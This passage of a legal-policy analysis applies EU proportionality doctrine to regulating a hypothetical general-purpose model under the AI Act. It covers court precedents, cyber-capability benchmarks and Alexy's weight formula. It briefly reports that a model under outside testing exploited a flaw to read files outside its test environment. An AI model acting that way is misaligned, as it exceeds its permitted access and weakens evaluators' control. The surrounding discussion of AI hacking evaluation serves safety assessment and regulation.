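The Commission's own reading is hard to apply in practice, because a developer may learn whether its model affects people's rights only after the model has broken into someone's systems, but needs to know beforehand whether it has to assess that risk. The guidelines also start a model's lifecycle at its main training run, so a developer that plans to release a model should already assess it during the internal phase. A company that decides never to release its strongest model might then have fewer duties than one that plans to sell it. If the aim is to prevent loss of control or cyberattacks, that difference is hard to defend as consistent, and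 the legislature would do better to settle it in the Act.

### Duties that fix a result and leave the means open

A regulator can also reduce the burden on a company by telling it what to achieve and letting it choose how. The Court of Justice considered such an order in *UPC Telekabel v Constantin Film* (2014). Two film companies had found a website offering their films without their consent and asked an Austrian court to make UPC, an internet provider, block the site. The first court told UPC to use specific methods, including blocking the site's domain name and its current internet address. The appeal court ordered only the result and left the method to UPC.

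UPC objected that users could get round every possible block and that some methods cost too much. The Court's advocate general thought an order without specific measures failed to balance the parties' rights. The Court disagreed, because UPC could choose the measures that best suited its resources and avoid a penalty by proving it had taken all reasonable ones. UPC did not have to make "unbearable sacrifices", particularly since it had not committed the infringement itself.

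The Court attached two conditions to protect users and rights holders. The measures must not unnecessarily keep users from lawful information, and they must prevent unlawful access or at least make it difficult and seriously discourage it. Wolters Kluwer's *CJEU in UPC Telekabel Wien* criticises the Court for giving no guidance on which measures are proportionate. The criticism is fair, because UPC had to guess how much blocking was enough, and risked a fine if it blocked too little or customer complaints if it blocked too much.

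*Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the case on upload filters, applied similar reasoning to legislation. Under Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive, platforms are liable for infringing uploads unless they make "best efforts", in line with professional diligence in the industry, to keep out works that rights holders have identified (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory). Poland argued that platforms should only have to seek licences and remove works after a complaint. The Court agreed that this would restrict speech less but found that it would protect copyright less effectively, so the alternative did not make the Article 17 rule unnecessary.

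The Court also accepted the open wording, which lets the rule adapt to changing circumstances and leaves platforms free to choose their methods. But it limited what "best efforts" can require. A platform may not use a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads, and it does not have to block material if it would first need to independently assess whether the material is lawful.

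The Commission can use both judgments to defend the freedom that Article 55 gives providers to choose their safeguards. A rule that prescribed one filter for every model would soon be out of date, and Model M's provider knows better than the Commission which safeguards work on its model. The judgments also suggest that a provider should not be fined if it took all reasonable measures and an attack still succeeded. Article 55 does not explicitly contain that defence, but under the guidelines mitigation should be "effective, adequate, and proportionate", and a court could read the article in the same way.

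The precedents give much less support to a duty that specifies neither the result nor the means. UPC knew which website to block, and the platforms receive information about particular works. Article 55 gives Model M's provider no such target, and freedom to choose the means helps little if the provider does not know what result would satisfy the duty.

Interpretation can narrow some of the open duties. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It applies proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule must have practical effect, to turn that commitment into priorities and a checklist. However, internal responsibilities are easier to list than acceptable levels of danger. Before it penalises Model M's provider for insufficient mitigation,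 the Commission should name the harm and state the reduction it expected. It can still leave the method to the provider.

The limits in the two judgments also matter. A filter that blocks every request to find flaws in software would also stop companies from testing their own defences, which is close to what the Court ruled out for uploads. The comparison is imperfect, because a successful attack on a hospital is far more serious than an illegal copy of a film and may justify more mistaken refusals. Even so, the provider should look for a way to allow legitimate testing.

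### Three harms from Model M

The table compares who could prevent three harms and where a duty would restrict companies least without losing effectiveness.

| Harm | Model M's provider | Company building the product | User or deployer | Least restrictive, equally effective point of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring | Documents known biases and announces new versions | Tests the tool's rankings | Employer checks results and can overrule them | Hiring company, with checks by the employer |
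| Help with a cyberattack | Tests the capability and limits suspicious use across all accounts | Checks customers of the coding assistant | Attacker ignores the rules | Provider, with targeted limits and access for legitimate testers |
| Wrong tutoring answers | Documents subjects in which the model is weak | Checks answers against the syllabus | Teachers and pupils report errors | Tutoring company |

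For biased hiring, the timing complicates the comparison, because the hiring company's high-risk duties start only in December 2027. It would be a poor solution for the AI Office to rely on Model M's provider to address the bias until then, because the provider cannot see most of the rankings and this would partly undo the legislature's decision to give the industry more time. Existing anti-discrimination laws also still apply to employers.

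The cyberattack is the only one of the three harms for which the main duty clearly belongs with the provider. An attacker refused by the coding assistant can switch to another product built on Model M, and only the provider can act across all those products. The necessity test still limits what the Commission can require of the provider. If restricting accounts that show signs of an attack works as well as refusing all security questions, the Commission cannot require the refusal. How much testing it may require first is a separate question.

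Wrong tutoring answers need the least restrictive measures. A pupil who learns a wrong date can usually correct it, and the tutoring company can check its own subjects much more cheaply than the provider can check every subject. It would sometimes be more efficient for the provider to correct a common arithmetic mistake once for all its customers, but that does not make a legal duty necessary if the tutoring company can catch the mistake with a calculator or switch to a better model.

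## Deciding how much model evaluation to require

Article 55 of the AI Act does not specify how thoroughly Model M's provider must test whether the model can help with a cyberattack. A set of multiple-choice questions costs almost nothing, while a long series of attacks on a simulated company network requires expert staff and a lot of computation. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, propose a method for choosing between such tests. Nine of them work at the AI Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity, and the paper came out of workshops that the Office organised. The method is a good public indication of how some of the Office's staff think, but it does not bind the Office.

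### The three steps applied to a test

The method applies the proportionality test to the requirement to run an evaluation. Because this requirement aims to produce information about a risk, the test is easier to apply to it than to an order to reduce harm. The Office can judge which of two evaluations reveals more about a model's hacking ability without knowing how many hospitals attackers would hit.

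To be suitable, an evaluation must provide a minimum amount of information about a particular risk. Mougan and colleagues use four criteria:

- Realistic: the test reflects real conditions, such as incomplete information, untidy computer systems and human behaviour.
- Sensitive: the score changes when the model's ability changes. A test that every model passes, or every model fails, says little.
- Specific: the test measures something that matters for the risk, such as one step in an attack.
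- Rigorous: the test follows the standards of measurement science, so that it measures what it is meant to and gives reliable results.

Each criterion is a matter of degree. Evaluators also have to consider who can use the model, what tools it has and, as in Alpharma, each step by which its output could lead to harm.

An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation provides at least as much information with less burden. Burden includes the cost of developing and running the evaluation, as well as intrusion, such as when evaluators need access to sensitive parts of the model or have to interrupt its service.

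At the balancing step, the Office asks whether the burden of an evaluation clearly outweighs the information the evaluation provides. This depends on the current estimate of the risk and how confident the Office is in it. If there is no estimate yet, the Office can use early signs such as the training data or the planned number of users. The provider's size also matters, as does whether the provider caused its own difficulties. For example, a company that set its launch date too early to fit in the tests has a weak complaint about delay.

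Mougan and colleagues note that regulators have some discretion in such technical assessments. Under the Munich microscope case, which they cite, regulators must also examine the matter carefully, so the Office would need a record showing that it had compared the available tests.

### The frontier and the escalation

The comparison can be drawn as a graph of burden against effectiveness, meaning how much an evaluation reveals. Each point is a specific evaluation, and each testing method is a curve because evaluators can run it with more tasks, more attempts or better tools. The points for which no other evaluation reveals as much with less burden form the Pareto frontier. An evaluation off the frontier fails the necessity step. Balancing means choosing a point on the frontier.

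The Office can choose that point in stages. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with tests that need few resources, such as fixed questions. A model that clearly fails simplified tasks is unlikely to succeed in the real world, so testing can stop there. If the result is unclear, suggests a higher risk or is close to the maximum score, evaluators move on to realistic tasks with longer running times and more tools. They continue until they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. Mougan and colleagues link this to the precautionary principle, which they think gives considerable weight to further testing while confidence is too low.

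### Three tests of hacking ability

Mougan and colleagues illustrate the method with the example of a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks).

*HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024) describes the cheapest of these evaluations. (Mavroudis is also a co-author of the proportionality paper.) The evaluation uses 14 flaws that the organisers of a security competition planted in a copy of Nginx, a widely used web server program. For each flaw, the model receives the files that contain it and has up to 15 attempts to write an input that triggers it. A full run cost between about $1 and $327, depending on the model. OpenAI's o1-preview triggered 13 of the 14 flaws for about $106.

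This test is useful for screening, because a model that cannot trigger a flaw in a file it has been given is unlikely to find one by itself in a large program. Success is weaker evidence that a model could carry out a real attack, since a real attacker would first have to find the file. Failures also need a closer look. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attacked the right place in one task but never wrote a web address long enough to cause the error, a mistake that a human user could easily have corrected. And o1-preview sometimes refused a task that it later solved, so a low score can reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability.

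*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 25 real software systems and 40 flaws for which organisations had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. The model has to find a flaw, exploit one it has been told about, or repair one. The best scores in 2025 were 12.5% for finding, 67.5% for exploiting and 90% for repairing. Running one model on one type of task cost between $5 and $368. Building the benchmark was the larger burden, because each system or task took up to tens of hours of manual work to add.

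BountyBench shows where a model gets stuck by varying how much evaluators tell it about a flaw: nothing, the general type of weakness, that type plus the title of the original report, or the whole report. A model that succeeds only with the whole report needs a skilled user, but one that succeeds without help could make an unskilled user dangerous.

The largest of the three benchmarks, *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects. The model receives a description of a flaw and the faulty code, and must write an input that crashes the faulty version but not the repaired one. The best result in 2025 was 22%. A full run cost about $3,000, so *CyberGym* also offers a random subset of 300 tasks. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training AI models for security work, used 200 tasks because running the full set at every stage of development took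 too many resources.

CyberGym's main task gives the model a description of the flaw and counts a crash as success. Mougan and colleagues therefore overstate what this task measures when they credit CyberGym with highly realistic tests of "end-to-end discovery and exploitation". Wang and colleagues, who created CyberGym, list exploitation as future work. CyberGym also has a harder setting without the description, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced only 3.5% of the flaws.

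Testing a model on more tasks makes its score more precise. If a model solves half of *n* independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*).

| Test | Tasks | Margin of error | What a clear failure suggests | What a clear success suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | 14 | ±26 points | Realistic attacks are probably out of reach | The model needs a harder test |
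| BountyBench | 40 of each type | ±15 points | Which stage of the work the model cannot do | The model can do that stage on real software |
| CyberGym, subset | 300 | ±6 points | The model cannot reliably reproduce known flaws | The model can turn a description into a working crash |
| CyberGym, full | 1,507 | ±2.5 points | As for the subset | As for the subset |

Running 1,507 tasks instead of 300 costs about five times as much and narrows the margin of error by roughly three percentage points. The full run would be hard to justify if the Office only needed to know whether a model scores closer to 20% or 60%.

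Mougan and colleagues conclude that each of the three methods includes some necessary evaluations, because each can provide information that the other two cannot provide at a lower cost. They think CyberGym is probably the most expensive, but the published figures suggest that this depends on the version. Running 300 CyberGym tasks would cost roughly $600, whereas the most expensive agent tested by Zhang and colleagues cost $862 to run on BountyBench's three types of task.

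### How the strongest models score now

These benchmarks have quickly become outdated. In April 2026, less than two months after the proportionality paper appeared, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had scored 83.1% across all 1,507 CyberGym tasks, according to Tech Jack Solutions. In November, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported that both open and closed models now routinely scored above 80% on CyberGym and similar benchmarks (*网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始*, 2026).

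Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes CyberGym as essentially saturated at a score of 83%. About 5% of the task descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. The best models cause some crash in at least 95% of tasks, but the instructions do not make clear that only the described flaw counts. CyberGym therefore can no longer show which of the best models is more dangerous. HonestCyberEval cannot show this either, because o1-preview had nearly solved it in 2024. Its solutions are also public, so newer models may have seen them in training.

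For a model at the frontier, CyberGym's standard task now fails the sensitivity criterion, and the Office would struggle to defend it as a suitable test. Developers have begun to move on. The cyber chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses four other capability tests. Some newer tests still separate the best models:

- Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones on FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. It solved none of the elite challenges. (One of Mougan's co-authors declares a stake in Irregular.)
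- Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) gives the score of a specialised OpenAI model on a benchmark that requires it to take control of a program. This leaves less room than it seems to. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's creators estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws allow such control, so the model may already have reached about three quarters of the possible maximum.
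- BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) uses 100 private web targets and gives the model no source code. The best of 31 configurations solved 22.

BB Arena also shows that an informative test can be cheap, since one small model solved nine targets at $1.24 each. Other tests can become cheaper too. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes OpenAI work in which recorded conversations often replaced an expensive simulated environment. A test that was on the frontier last year may therefore be unnecessary now.

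Even demanding tests can saturate. The UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's newest models took over its hardest network in every completed run. But how well a test distinguishes between levels of capability depends on the model being tested. If Model M is two years behind the leaders, it may score in the middle of the range on CyberGym, where the benchmark is still informative. Its provider could then fairly object to having to run a test designed for the most advanced models.

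Anthropic ran a simulated influence campaign with a version of Mythos 5.1 that had no safeguards, and the score fell within the range associated with one of the company's risk thresholds. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people. It was right that such a score does not prove danger, but under the escalation that Mougan and colleagues propose, an inconclusive result is a reason to run a harder test.

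### Choosing a test for Model M

Suppose the Office is considering four evaluations to find out whether Model M could break into a poorly defended company network without human help. All the figures in this example are invented. The informativeness score is an expert panel's rating out of 100.

| Evaluation | Cost (invented) | Informativeness (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws, files supplied | €2,000 | 30 |
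| Paid-for flaws in real systems | €60,000 | 60 |
| 300 known flaws to reproduce | €40,000 | 70 |
| Simulated company network | €400,000 | 90 |

If suitability requires an informativeness of at least 25, all four tests pass. The test on paid-for flaws fails the necessity step because reproducing known flaws costs €20,000 less and is more informative. On the graph, the test on paid-for flaws is therefore dominated, while the other three are on the frontier. Each extra point of informativeness costs €950 when moving from planted flaws to known flaws, and €18,000 when moving from known flaws to the network.

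Whether the last step is worth that much depends on the risk. Suppose the Office initially puts the chance that Model M has this ability at 10%, and starts with the planted-flaws test. Of the models with the ability, 98% pass, but so do 40% of the models without the ability. Failing this screening test is therefore much more informative than passing it. If Model M fails, the probability falls to (0.1 × 0.02) / (0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.4%, and there is little reason to continue. If it passes, the probability rises only to about 21%.

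With the estimate at 21%, the €40,000 test is easy to justify. Suppose 90% of capable models and 15% of the others pass it. A failure would lower the estimate to about 3%, and the simulated network test would look excessive. A pass would raise it to about 62%, and the Office could reasonably require the network test before release. These figures treat the two results as independent evidence, which exaggerates their combined value if both tests use the same kind of flaw.

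The estimate can also change without a test. For example, if the provider decided to publish Model M's parameters, the model's refusals would offer little protection, and a more demanding test before release would be easier to justify. Current practice falls well short of such testing. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of models with downloadable parameters and found that only one met all four of its proposed approaches, while most met none.

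### The same logic in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice of July 2025 predates the proportionality paper but follows much of the same reasoning. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the Code develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, then choose evaluation methods appropriate for the model and the risk. This corresponds to the specificity criterion, because a scenario about stolen hospital records requires a different test from one about election propaganda.

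The Code also requires signatories to run "lighter-touch" evaluations while they develop and sell a model, at trigger points they set in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute. These evaluations can be automated and do not have to meet all of the Code's quality requirements. Depending on the results, signatories extend the assessment or carry out a complete one.

The Code is stricter than the method of Mougan and colleagues in one respect. It requires a company to complete a full assessment, including state-of-the-art evaluations, before it releases the model, whatever the lighter tests show. However, a recital allows a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. If Model M failed the screening test, its provider could rely on that recital, but the Office might reply that a remaining probability of 0.4% does not conclusively rule out the risk.

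Other recitals name the principles of proportionality and precaution. Under proportionality, the degree of scrutiny should match the risk at each point in the model's life, and companies need not repeat an assessment that is still appropriate. Under precaution, companies should consider trends in research and adoption when the data do not yet allow a complete assessment. The Code has no rule for which principle prevails when they conflict, but it does require a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that evaluators did not bring out all of the model's capabilities.

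The Code also encourages companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, which could reduce the burden considerably. BountyBench, for example, took many hours to build, but a company that reuses it avoids that work. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the work on the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. Sharing matters most for providers outside that group. At the balancing step, Model M's provider could argue that the full procedure was designed for larger companies with more capable models.

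### Where the method still depends on judgement

The informativeness scores are the weakest part of the example, because no common scale for informativeness exists. Endor Labs, a security company, tested whether Claude Fable 5 could repair flaws without breaking the software, and the model produced secure code in only 19% of cases. Anthropic had reported strong results for the same model on tests that mostly measured attacks. Neither result is wrong, but there is no way to convert one into the other. Even the dominated test in the example is ruled out only because a single score doesn't show which flaws a test covers. CyberGym covers only errors in how programs handle memory, so it leaves out other flaws found in real web services, such as faulty permission checks. If the Office were worried about websites, it might have good reason to keep the more expensive test.

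Mougan and colleagues acknowledge this and say regulators will need several measures of informativeness, and then a judgement about whether the remaining differences matter. That judgement can decide the necessity step, because almost every test covers something the others miss. An authority that counts every difference will almost never find a test unnecessary. In the cyber case, the necessity step eliminated none of the three methods. The step works better within a single method, where it can rule out, for example, running 1,507 tasks when 300 would do. When comparing methods, the Office should explain what the cheaper test leaves out and which decision the missing information could change. A court can check that explanation even if it cannot rank the tests itself.

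A test is also limited to the scenarios its designers thought of. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark that combines attacks on websites with attacks inside company networks, is more realistic than most but leaves out phishing, attacks on cloud accounts and attacks through software suppliers, so a model could do badly on it and still write excellent phishing emails. The Code partly addresses this by requiring open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour. Such testing is valuable but does not fit the graph well, because nobody knows beforehand how much it will reveal. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, for example, the model used a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment, an incident Anthropic rated as low in severity. The Office could set a budget for open-ended testing, but it would struggle to prove that the last week of testing would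 be worth the money.

Mougan and colleagues do not set a minimum for how much information an evaluation must provide to be suitable, which is the most serious gap for a company that has to comply. They list this among the problems that still need research. They also do not say how much confidence is enough to stop testing. Since they give precaution considerable weight until confidence is adequate, an authority that never defines "adequate" could keep asking for more tests.

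The Code offers a partial solution. Signatories must normally define measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. An evaluation could count as informative enough if it can reliably show whether the model has reached the next level. Suppose Model M's provider has promised stronger safeguards once the model can take over a defended network. A test using planted flaws cannot show whether the model has reached that level unless the model fails badly, but a test on a simulated network probably can. However, the provider sets its own levels and could choose ones that are easy to test but are poor indicators of danger. The Office would then have to challenge the level before it could show that the test was inadequate.

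## Weighing the burden against a harm of unknown size

Tests can show what Model M can do, but at the balancing step a court also needs some idea of how much harm a restriction would prevent. The provider can estimate its own burden fairly well, but the harm prevented is harder to estimate because it depends on what people would otherwise have done with the model.

*On Balancing and Subsumption* (Alexy, 2003) is the best-known attempt to express this comparison as a formula. Its "weight formula" reconstructs how Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasons, but EU courts do not use it. The formula is still useful for AI models because it treats the quality of the evidence as a separate factor, showing how much weak evidence should count against the side relying on it.

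### The weight formula

Under Alexy's Law of Balancing, the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. Alexy grades both sides as light, moderate or serious. In a German tobacco case, the duty to print health warnings interfered only lightly with producers' freedom to pursue their profession, whereas the health risks of smoking were serious, and the Federal Constitutional Court called it obvious that the duty was justified.

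The grades also apply to losses that nobody can count. The satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and later a "cripple", and a court in Düsseldorf ordered it to pay him 12,000 German marks. The Federal Constitutional Court considered the damages a serious interference with freedom of expression. The magazine had made the same kind of joke about several other people, so "born murderer" was at most a moderate injury and damages for it were disproportionate. Calling him a "cripple" was a serious injury because it humiliated a disabled man, and the Court let the damages for it stand.

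The formula turns these grades into numbers:

weight of the restricted right = (*I*₁ × *W*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *W*₂ × *R*₂)

The top line describes the right that the measure restricts, and the bottom line describes the interest that it protects. *I*₁ is how severely the measure interferes with the right, and *I*₂ is how badly the protected interest would suffer without the measure. *W* is abstract weight, or importance regardless of the circumstances. For example, the right to life has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes. *R* is the reliability of the evidence about how the measure affects each side.

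Intensity and abstract weight can each be 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). Reliability is 1 if the evidence is reliable, 1/2 if it is plausible and 1/4 if it is not evidently false. These levels correspond to three degrees of strictness with which the Federal Constitutional Court reviews a legislature's factual assumptions. If the result is above 1, the right prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If it is below 1, the measure stands. A result of exactly 1 is a tie.

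### A restriction on Model M

Suppose the Commission orders Model M's provider to block part of the model's ability to find software flaws, because attackers could use it against hospitals. Such attacks would seriously harm security (4). The order would burden the business moderately (2), since the provider would lose some customers but could keep selling the model. That burden is certain, and the two abstract weights are equal and cancel out, so the weight of the provider's freedom is 2 / (4 × *R*), where *R* is the reliability of the Commission's evidence.

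With the burden in the numerator, a reliability of 1/4 gives a result of 2, and the restriction fails. At 1/2 the result is 1, a tie. At 1 it is 0.5, and the restriction stands. The harm and the burden are the same in all three cases, so the outcome depends only on the reliability of the evidence, which is hard to establish for a model with open-ended uses.

The same calculation for lighter and heavier burdens, always against a serious harm, gives these results:

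| Burden on the provider | Not evidently false (1/4) | Plausible (1/2) | Reliable (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1), such as a duty to report | 1, tie | 0.5, stands | 0.25, stands |
| Moderate (2), such as blocking one capability | 2, fails | 1, tie | 0.5, stands |
| Serious (4), such as withdrawing the model | 4, fails | 2, fails | 1, tie |

This pattern follows what Alexy calls the Epistemic Law of Balancing, under which a heavier interference with a right needs more certain premises.

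Reliability depends on the evidence that the measure would work as well as the evidence that the danger exists. The Commission might have excellent evidence that Model M can break into networks, but because attackers could switch to another model, it might have only plausible evidence that blocking this ability would protect hospitals. *R* would then be 1/2 at most.

The reliability of the provider's evidence also counts, and may fall to 1/2 if the provider complains of lost customers but has no figures. Even against the weakest evidence of harm, the result is then (2 × 1/2) / (4 × 1/4) = 1, so the two sides tie where the restriction would otherwise have failed. Amazon's evidence would have been discounted in this way, because the company gave no estimate of its costs when it challenged the platform rules.

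Reliability also differs from probability, which has no separate factor in the formula. If good evidence shows that an attack is very unlikely, *R* should stay high and the low probability should reduce *I*₂. If nobody knows how likely the attack is, *R* should be low. Lowering both because of the same gap in knowledge would count that gap twice.

### What a tie means

When the two sides weigh equally, balancing does not determine the result. According to Alexy's *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, the state is then free to take the measure or not, and the legislature in particular has discretion. This partly answers a criticism that *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* traces to the German constitutional lawyer Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, who feared that proportionality review would take decisions away from the democratic process.

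The AI Office has a weaker claim to that discretion because it is unelected. But in the *Titanic* case, the tie over the second insult led the constitutional judges to leave a regional court's award in place. This suggests that a tie protects the decision of whichever body had the power to make it. For a restriction on Model M, the parties would therefore argue mostly about whether the Commission's evidence is plausible or merely not evidently false.

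EU courts often allow an authority more room than the formula does. Under lenient review, a restriction with a result of 2 might survive because it is not *manifestly* disproportionate. Alexy treats a test that bans only gross disproportionality as ordinary balancing with some added discretion. *Una vez más*, a critique of the formula, objects that the laws of balancing only limit discretion, whereas the formula favours one side. That objection fits EU law well, since EU judges usually ask whether the authority went too far, not whether they would have struck the same balance.

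### Whether the numbers mean anything

An older objection is that rights and interests are incommensurable, meaning they have no common unit. Damages of 12,000 marks and an insult, for example, seem to have very little in common. Alexy replies that the court compares how important each is under the constitution. People may disagree about that importance, but they are arguing about the same question, and a rough scale is enough to express their answers.

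That is a good answer to the claim that balancing is impossible, but it does not justify the arithmetic. Petersen (2013), in *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones*, points out that multiplying and dividing require a ratio scale, on which 4 is twice as much as 2. A judge can rank three insults without knowing whether the worst is four times as bad as the mildest.

Alexy concedes that the numbers only illustrate the structure of the argument and that the real premises are judgments. This makes no difference when both sides have equally good evidence, because a serious harm then outweighs a moderate burden whatever numbers they are given. It matters a great deal for Model M, where a serious but doubtful harm has to be compared with a moderate but certain burden, and a ranking alone cannot show which should prevail.

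The result can depend on how finely the scale is divided. Alexy also proposes a scale with nine grades, from 1 to 256, each double the one before. On that scale, a burden in the middle of the moderate range is 16 and a harm in the middle of the serious range is 128. At a reliability of 1/4, the weight of the provider's freedom is 16 / (128 × 1/4) = 0.5, so the restriction stands. The restriction failed on the simple scale with the same facts. Dividing reliability into nine grades as well, from 1 down to 1/256, would reverse the result again.

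The German decision on cannabis shows another weakness of the formula, which can reveal that the grades are inconsistent but not which one is wrong. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the criminal ban although the legislature's view that the ban was necessary was only "maintainable", which corresponds to a reliability of 1/2. Alexy infers from this that, since the harm can be at most 4, the interference with liberty can be at most 2, or moderate. But someone facing prison might reasonably call it serious, in which case either the ban should have failed or the evidence was better than the Court acknowledged.

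These objections don't defeat balancing itself. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that Alexy's theory reflects the German case law only partly, and fits especially badly where the court finds a statute unconstitutional. Criticism of the formula therefore need not apply to the proportionality test. Petersen accepts that criticism of balancing matters in practice only if there is a convincing alternative, and Borowski agrees in his reply, *On Apples and Oranges*. The Commission would be unwise to put a quotient in a decision about Model M, but it should explain its judgment on each factor.

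### Building scenarios

The formula gives no method for deciding whether a harm is serious or the evidence for it plausible. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues try to supply part of such a method in *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence* by combining balancing with risk scenarios taken from climate research. They were writing about the draft AI Act of May 2023, which they thought classified systems too rigidly by field of use.

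Their scenarios have four elements. In an attack on a hospital, the *hazard* is Model M's ability to exploit software flaws. The *exposure* is the set of hospitals and patients that an attacker could reach. The *vulnerability* is whatever makes damage more likely, such as unpatched software or a lack of security staff. The *response* is what already reduces the risk, including the provider's monitoring and the hospital's backups.

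The elements also interact. Old software and a shortage of staff may each be manageable alone but dangerous together, and an attack on patient records can lead to cancelled operations. Novelli and colleagues add the risks that regulation creates, such as those from whatever replaces a banned system. If Model M were banned, its replacement might have weaker safeguards.

A matrix of severity and likelihood then assigns the scenario to one of the draft Act's risk categories, and a version of the weight formula checks whether that category is proportionate. The main example is the draft's proposed ban on software that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes. The software is meant to serve public safety, so the ban's interference with public safety gets the top grade of 16, and public safety has an abstract weight of 4. The competing principle, that punishment must be based on personal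 guilt, gets 4 for importance and 4 for abstract weight. The result is (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4.

The ban would fail under the original formula because its result, 4, is above 1. Novelli and colleagues accept any result from 1 to 4 because they want to identify only grossly disproportionate measures. They regard a result below 1 as a sign that the measure is too soft.

They leave out reliability for simplicity, which changes the result for Model M. A moderate burden set against a serious harm gives 2 / 4 = 0.5, so their method would treat the restriction as too lenient, however poor the evidence. With reliability at 1/4, the result is 2, which is within their acceptable range. An authority that adopted the method would have to add reliability back.

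A worse problem is that the matrix places a harm of the highest severity in the "limited" risk category if its likelihood is below 20%. Few people would accept only light transparency rules for a model with a 15% chance of causing a major disaster. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that others might set the boundaries differently.

They recommend scenarios especially for general-purpose AI. Nobody can foresee which values a model will affect without foreseeing its purposes, and they see scenarios as the only way to avoid treating all general-purpose models alike. Scenarios have an advantage over a compute threshold, which does not depend on a model's users or safeguards. But somebody has to think of a scenario before anyone can score it. Their worked example has a single known purpose, so it does not show how to deal with uses that nobody has listed.

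### Probability, severity and how to combine them

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm, and all three terms are open to interpretation. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that a company can make a risk look large or small by choosing how to interpret them.

The probability of a serious harm depends on whether it is measured per conversation or per year. Suppose, using invented figures, that one conversation in 100 million with Model M contributes to a serious harm, and that people have a billion conversations with it a year. The risk per conversation is tiny, but the expected number of serious harms is about ten a year. If the harms are independent, the chance of a year without any is about 1 in 22,000.

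Rare events are also hard to measure. If the provider reviews a million conversations and finds no harm, a simple count puts the probability of harm at zero. A cautious estimate would use the top of the 95% confidence range, which is about three in a million. Both estimates fit the data, but the second implies about 3,000 harms over a billion conversations.

Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever method suits them, and recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. A provider that relies on simple counts has an incentive to collect little data, because its count stays at zero for harms it never looks for. The cautious estimate also gives providers a reason to look, since the upper limit would rise to about three in 10,000 if the provider reviewed only 10,000 conversations.

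Severity has no natural unit. The Commission concluded in its impact assessment for the Act that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in money. Courts sometimes put a price on them. One ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred to a non-EU country, but that figure gives little guidance on what a loss of free speech is worth. Gasiola and colleagues therefore prefer to rank harms, much as the weight formula does.

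Multiplying a harm's probability by its severity can give a small product even for a catastrophe, if the catastrophe is very unlikely. Gasiola and colleagues therefore suggest a "severity-first" approach, in which the regulator first identifies the harms that would be severe enough and then concentrates on estimating their probability. They think the Act already works roughly this way, since it prohibits some practices because of how severe the interference is and treats probability as a secondary question.

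For Model M, a severity-first approach would mean studying cyberattacks and biological weapons before wrong answers in the tutoring service. This is sensible because it directs scarce evidence to where it matters most. But evidence is still needed, and even a harm that is terrible to imagine should go through the second stage.

### Uses that nobody has listed

The most serious difficulty with a general-purpose model is that uses nobody has thought of may cause more harm than all the known ones. Suppose the Commission estimates the yearly harm from the tutor, the coding assistant and the hiring tool at €3 million. If an unlisted use could cause anything between nothing and €3 billion, the total could be anywhere from €3 million to just over €3 billion, and the estimate for the known uses barely affects that range.

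More data from current users helps only to a limited extent. The confidence interval for a million conversations assumes that future conversations will resemble past ones, and a new product or a new group of attackers breaks that assumption.

Ebers distinguishes risks in the strict sense, where people know the probabilities, from two kinds of unknown. With a "known unknown", people know what might happen but not how likely it is. With an "unknown unknown", they are not even aware of the possible harm. Model M's help with an attack on a hospital is a known unknown, so the Commission can collect evidence about it and a court can judge how reliable that evidence is. With an unknown unknown, there is no claim whose reliability anyone could rate, even at 1/4.

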